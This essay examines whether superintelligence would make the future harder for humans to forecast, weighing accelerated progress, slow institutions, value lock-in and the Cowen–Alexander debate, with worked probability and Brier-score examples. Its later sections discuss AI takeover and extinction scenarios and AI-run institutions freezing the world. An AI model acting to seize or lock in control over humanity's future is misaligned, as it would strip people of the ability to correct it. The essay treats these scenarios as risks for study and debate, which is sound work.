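According to one argument, people have never foreseen the long-run effects of great changes, so superintelligence can't take that ability away. Its best defender is Robin Hanson, who in 1998 expected the future to be hard to see in the usual way, rather than hidden behind the wall Vinge described. Another contributor to that year's symposium thought the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody has a good model of how technology and society shape each other. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that powerful technologies from cars to social media have had unpredictable effects on society. They think people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have prepared for an industrial world, but would have wasted their time trying to predict electricity or computers.

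The argument works for questions on which forecasters have almost no skill. In the Fragile Families Challenge, the best model of evictions had an R² of about 0.05, which leaves little accuracy to lose. But people can predict some things. The nuclear specialists in Tetlock's 25-year study had half the error of someone who always gave the base rate, an advantage they would lose if their knowledge of reactors and governments stopped being relevant.

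Forecasts could also get worse on questions where forecasters can't tell one case from another. Someone who gives every family a 6% chance of eviction doesn't know which families will be evicted, but her Brier score is 0.056 if 6% of them are. Suppose superintelligence disrupted the economy and the rate rose to 30% before anyone noticed. Her score would worsen to 0.27. A forecaster who knew the new rate would still score 0.21, so the other 0.06 would come from relying on an outdated base rate. Insurers and governments that plan around such rates would suffer too.

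The future can therefore become harder to foresee. Perhaps superintelligence would make only a difference of degree, but such differences can matter a great deal. For example, Hanson's dispute with Vinge was mainly about timing.

A shrinking forecast horizon does the most damage when it falls below the time people need to act. Suppose a city takes ten years to plan and build a metro line, and can forecast 20 years ahead where its residents will live. If the horizon fell to 12 years, the city could still plan the line with some confidence. A further drop to eight years would be smaller but do more damage, because the city would have to commit the money before it could forecast whether the line would have passengers.

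### A century in a decade

Superintelligence could shorten the forecast horizon by speeding up change. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the best case for this speedup in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, arguing that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade.

Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the cost of running an AI model of a given quality falls about tenfold each year, while the computing power available to run models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would allow 25 times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. They might not make 25 times as many discoveries, since people tend to make the easy ones first, but MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only a tenfold speed-up. According to a summary of their paper,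 progress should still be very rapid if growth in computing power stops soon.

Their argument depends on AI being able to replace human researchers. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) reported that expert reviewers had firmly rejected the papers that leading AI agents wrote in a test of open-ended AI research. AI had by then solved a major open problem in mathematics, so it was closer to replacing researchers in some fields than in others.

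To illustrate such a pace, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. In this scenario, astronauts land on the moon in 1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within 24 hours, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

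In the simple model of persistence described earlier, a status quo with a 2% chance of ending each year has a 60% chance of lasting 25 years. At ten times the pace, each year carries ten years' worth of risk, so the chance of surviving one year is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%. The chance of lasting 2.5 years is then 60%, and the chance of lasting 25 years is 0.98²⁵⁰, or about 0.6%. The Brier scores in the table are for a forecaster who knows only the yearly risk.

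| Years ahead | Chance of survival, ordinary pace | Chance of survival, ten times the pace | Brier score, ordinary pace | Brier score, ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 82% | 0.02 | 0.15 |
| 2.5 | 95% | 60% | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 90% | 36% | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 82% | 13% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 60% | 0.6% | 0.24 | 0.006 |

Acceleration makes the short-range forecasts much worse but the 25-year forecast almost perfect, because the status quo will almost certainly be gone by then. But predicting that doesn't reveal what will replace it. If each new arrangement is as fragile as the last, we should expect about five changes in 25 years, or one every five years instead of one every 50.

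The calculation assumes that the fast pace lasts for all 25 years, which amounts to 250 years of ordinary change. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue for only a century's worth of change. If the pace returned to normal after ten years, the 25 years would carry 115 years' worth of risk, and the status quo would have about a 10% chance of lasting through them.

It also assumes that forecasters don't speed up. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that if everything sped up equally, history would follow the same course, only faster. But people wouldn't think or learn any faster, so for them it would be like living through a century of ordinary technological progress while awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Superforecasters who can now forecast 300 days ahead might manage only 30. AI forecasters could restore some of that range for people who trusted them, although this would no longer be purely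 human foresight.

The weakest assumption is that everything that can end the status quo speeds up tenfold. If only half of the yearly risk comes from technology and the rest stays the same, the status quo has a 6% chance of lasting 25 years. If only a tenth comes from technology, the chance is 38%. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves expect an uneven speed-up, with more progress in mathematics and computer science than in drug development, where experiments are slow. The record so far also suggests that progress in AI is only weakly linked to change in the wider world. AI's abilities have exceeded most of the recent forecasts but have not yet had a large effect on economic growth or employment.

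### Does a world that resists steering stay ordinary?

Unpredictability might also keep the effects of superintelligence small. On this view, nobody can steer what they can't predict, so a superintelligence couldn't carry out grand plans. History would still depend mostly on the forces that shape it now, and forecasters could keep using the past as a guide.

Heninger's work on chaos supports part of this argument, but professional pinball players show that correcting quickly can often replace predicting far ahead. A more serious objection is that an agent can change the world without being able to steer it. Nobody decided that farming would replace hunting and gathering, and no printer planned the religious wars that followed the printing press. If a superintelligence caused changes on that scale and couldn't control them, its effects would be harder to foresee, because we couldn't infer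 them from its goals.

A better reason to expect ordinary effects is that many changes depend on slow institutions. Max More argued in 1998 that a superintelligence would need money and the cooperation of people and companies, so it would mostly have to work at their pace. He noted that businesses had used computers for decades before clear productivity gains appeared, and he expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Kapoor and colleagues, the best current defenders of this view, expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the speed of human and organizational change will do more to determine how fast society changes.

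One slow step can limit a whole process. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, with four for research and eight for trials and approval. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the drug still takes 8.4 years.

Some of this slowness is justified. Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, reports that in fields where mistakes are dangerous, AI use lags decades behind what developers have invented. One widely used tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Farrell and Shalizi (2026) go further in *AI as Social Technology*. They think it is a scandal that Vinge's singularity still shapes the debate, and they argue that even human-level AI won't produce a bureaucracy that can do without people.

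MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that institutions won't speed up much, but conclude that the world would become harder to manage. Which side is right depends on whether a change needs an institution's consent. A slow regulator delays a new drug, because the drug can't legally be sold until it's approved, but a computer virus can spread without approval before the regulator responds.

Institutions can also move faster when they want to. The United States took about three years to go from launching the Manhattan Project to bombing Hiroshima. Kapoor and colleagues treat drug trials as a problem to work on rather than a fixed limit, and ask whether computer simulations could replace some of the testing. Someone forecasting AI's effects on medicine would then have to predict whether and when governments will allow this.

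Even if institutions slow AI's effects, those effects may not be foreseeable. Narayanan and Kapoor, who defend the slow-institutions view, say that AI's effects on society in three to five years are "anyone's guess", even if people only adopt abilities that AI already has. AI companions surprised most observers, as did the delusions that some users developed while talking to flattering chatbots. By their account, the election manipulation that many people had predicted hadn't materialized by 2025. They also cite a 2021 essay about what 2026 would look like by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*. His predictions about the technology proved remarkably accurate, but he conceded that his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction overall.

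Slow change gives people time to notice an effect and respond to it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't trust anyone to predict surprises, so they want governments to prepare for them.

### Could someone hold the future fixed?

Superintelligence might also make parts of the future easier to predict by preventing them from changing. *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the best case for this. Until now, rulers have died, their successors have wanted different things, and later generations have reinterpreted constitutions. Finnveden and colleagues argue that advanced AI would make it technically possible to preserve a detailed set of values without errors, and to run institutions that pursued those values for millions of years or more. They call this *lock-in*, and do not argue that it is likely.

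Copying is one reason why digital values could last so long. Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its founding values, and each has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year. Once a year, it compares the copies and corrects any that differs from the other two. The majority goes wrong only if at least two copies fail in the same year, which has a chance of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

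With five copies, the chance is about one in 100,000 a year. If that were an institution's only risk, it would have a 99% chance of lasting 1,000 years, compared with almost no chance at the 2% yearly risk used above.

These figures depend on the copies failing independently. A mistake in the original values would appear in every copy, so comparing the copies would not reveal it. The institution would also have to survive its enemies, which would be much harder if several superintelligences were about equally strong.

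Even perfect lock-in would help forecasters very little unless they knew what would be preserved. Suppose ten kinds of government seem equally likely to be in power in 2100, and whichever wins will last forever. The best forecast for the year 3000 would then be as good as the one for 2100, but it would still give each kind only a 10% chance. People in 2101 would know which had won, so they could predict much further ahead than we can.

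Lock-in would also cover only what its creators chose to preserve. A regime might fix who governs but leave music, science and family life to change in ways nobody could foresee.

Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because of the possibility of lock-in, in which societies become stable for billions of years. He reasoned that events in this century could then affect that whole future in predictable ways. But in *Weak point in "most important century"* he named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

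Lock-in could also follow rapid change. If a superintelligence transformed the world for ten years and then froze it, forecasts made today would get worse for the first ten years and no worse after that.

### Cowen's plunge

People also disagree about what to do if nobody can foresee AI's effects. The economist Tyler Cowen argued for going ahead in a March 2023 blog post, republished by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI*. Cowen (2023) writes that nobody at the start of printing or fossil fuel use had any real idea of the changes these would bring, and that nobody is good at predicting even the medium-term results of such radical technologies. He concludes that the right response to warnings of human extinction is "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely.

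Cowen also suspects that arguing about the distant future makes people too pessimistic, because it is easier to describe destruction than to explain how a complicated society will hold together. He thinks we can't keep things as they are anyway, since the long period of slow technological change and American dominance is ending, and he concludes that we should "take the plunge". He doesn't oppose safety work and has funded some of it.

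Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that because nobody can predict what will happen, everything will be fine. In his example, if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth, nobody would know what was going to happen, but that would be no reason to relax.

Alexander then tried to construct a stronger version of Cowen's argument: extinction may be unlikely because none of the hundred or so major inventions since farming began killed everyone. But if the reference class is instead the dozen or so times that a more intelligent species of human replaced its predecessor, the base rate is near 100%. The second comparison has its own problems, since none of those species built its successor on purpose, but it shows that anyone arguing from a base rate has to defend their choice of reference class.

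Being one of a hundred possible outcomes doesn't make extinction unlikely, because anyone can lengthen the list by splitting the harmless outcomes into more detailed ones. For example, the outcome in which the aliens are missionaries can be split by whether they hand out food. Tetlock's experts made a related mistake with the detailed scenarios for Canada.

Alexander makes a similar slip himself. He says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Applied to AI, that rule would give 50% each to "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI changes little", which adds up to 150% for three outcomes that can't happen together. His own estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction doesn't depend on the rule. He says it comes from thinking about the question at length, and he criticizes Cowen for offering only the phrase "distant possibility"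 instead of a number.

The weakest point in Cowen's essay is that he doesn't apply his agnosticism to his own forecasts. He expects the good effects of AI to considerably outweigh the bad and thinks it may extend American dominance, but if nobody can foresee such things, he can't either. He could reply that technology has usually been worth having in the long run, but that is a base rate too, and he would need to argue that superintelligence belongs in the same category as printing and fire.

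Cowen's point about standing still holds despite Alexander's criticism, since the world will change whatever we do about AI. But that doesn't mean we should go ahead at full speed, because people can still choose how fast to develop AI and how much to spend on making it safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner, later a researcher at OpenAI, makes this point in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*. He adds that some of the people building these systems had correctly predicted the recent AI progress that Cowen called unpredictable. That is good evidence that some people can foresee what AI will be able to do, but Cowen's claim was about its effects, which forecasters have usually found harder to predict.

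### Confident predictions of disaster

Uncertainty is an equally poor argument for doom. Someone who says that nobody can predict what a superintelligence will do, so it will probably kill us, makes the same mistake as Cowen in the opposite direction.

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, overstates the claims of *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by criticizing both for asserting that superintelligence will almost certainly destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. Humanity survives in one of *AI 2027*'s two endings. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares don't commit to a date, though they are very confident that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would end in disaster.

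They base that confidence on the chess argument described earlier, not on ignorance. An unpredictable world doesn't refute that argument, but they still need evidence that a conflict with a superintelligence would be as one-sided as the chess game. *Wizards and prophets of AI* reduces most of the case for disaster to the claim that the superior intelligence is always in control. Skeptics think there are too many unknowns to make that projection confidently.

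Cowen mocks nine-part arguments for disaster, and long arguments do deserve suspicion. If each of nine steps has a 90% chance of being right given the ones before it, the chance that all nine are right is 0.9⁹, or 39%. To be 91% confident in the conclusion, one would have to be 99% sure of each step. But multiplying the chances this way makes sense only if the disaster requires every step. If it could happen in any of three independent ways, each with a 30% chance, the chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.7³, or 66%.

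The risk of disaster can still be large even when the future is too uncertain to predict disaster confidently. A 39% chance of human extinction would be the most urgent problem in the world. Dismissing the danger requires evidence that the chance is very small, and the difficulty of forecasting isn't evidence of that.

### Which questions would get harder?

Superintelligence would probably affect human foresight differently for different questions. The last column of the table is a judgment, since nobody has measured these effects.

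| Question, asked once superintelligence exists | What bears on it most | Likely change in human foresight |
|---|---|---|
| Will this new drug be on sale within two years? | Slow institutions | Small, unless governments change how they test drugs |
| Will this family lose its home next year? | Forecasters had little skill to begin with | Little loss in telling families apart, but the base rate may shift |
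| Will today's largest company still be the largest in five years? | Faster change | Worse, because the status quo becomes a poor guide |
| Which weapons will matter most in 20 years? | Faster change and more discoveries | Much worse, because important possibilities will be missing from any list |
| Who will govern in the year 3000? | Lock-in | Better, but only for people who know which regime has won |
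| Will AI kill everyone? | Its goals and the size of its advantage | Unclear, and the difficulty of forecasting doesn't make either answer the default |

The arguments conflict on some questions, such as where a country's borders will be in 25 years. Borders have changed slowly, and the treaties and armies that protect them might hold for years after superintelligence arrives. But new weapons could shift the balance of power between two countries within months, and a dominant power could later prevent any border from changing. A forecaster would have to judge which of these will happen, and in what order.
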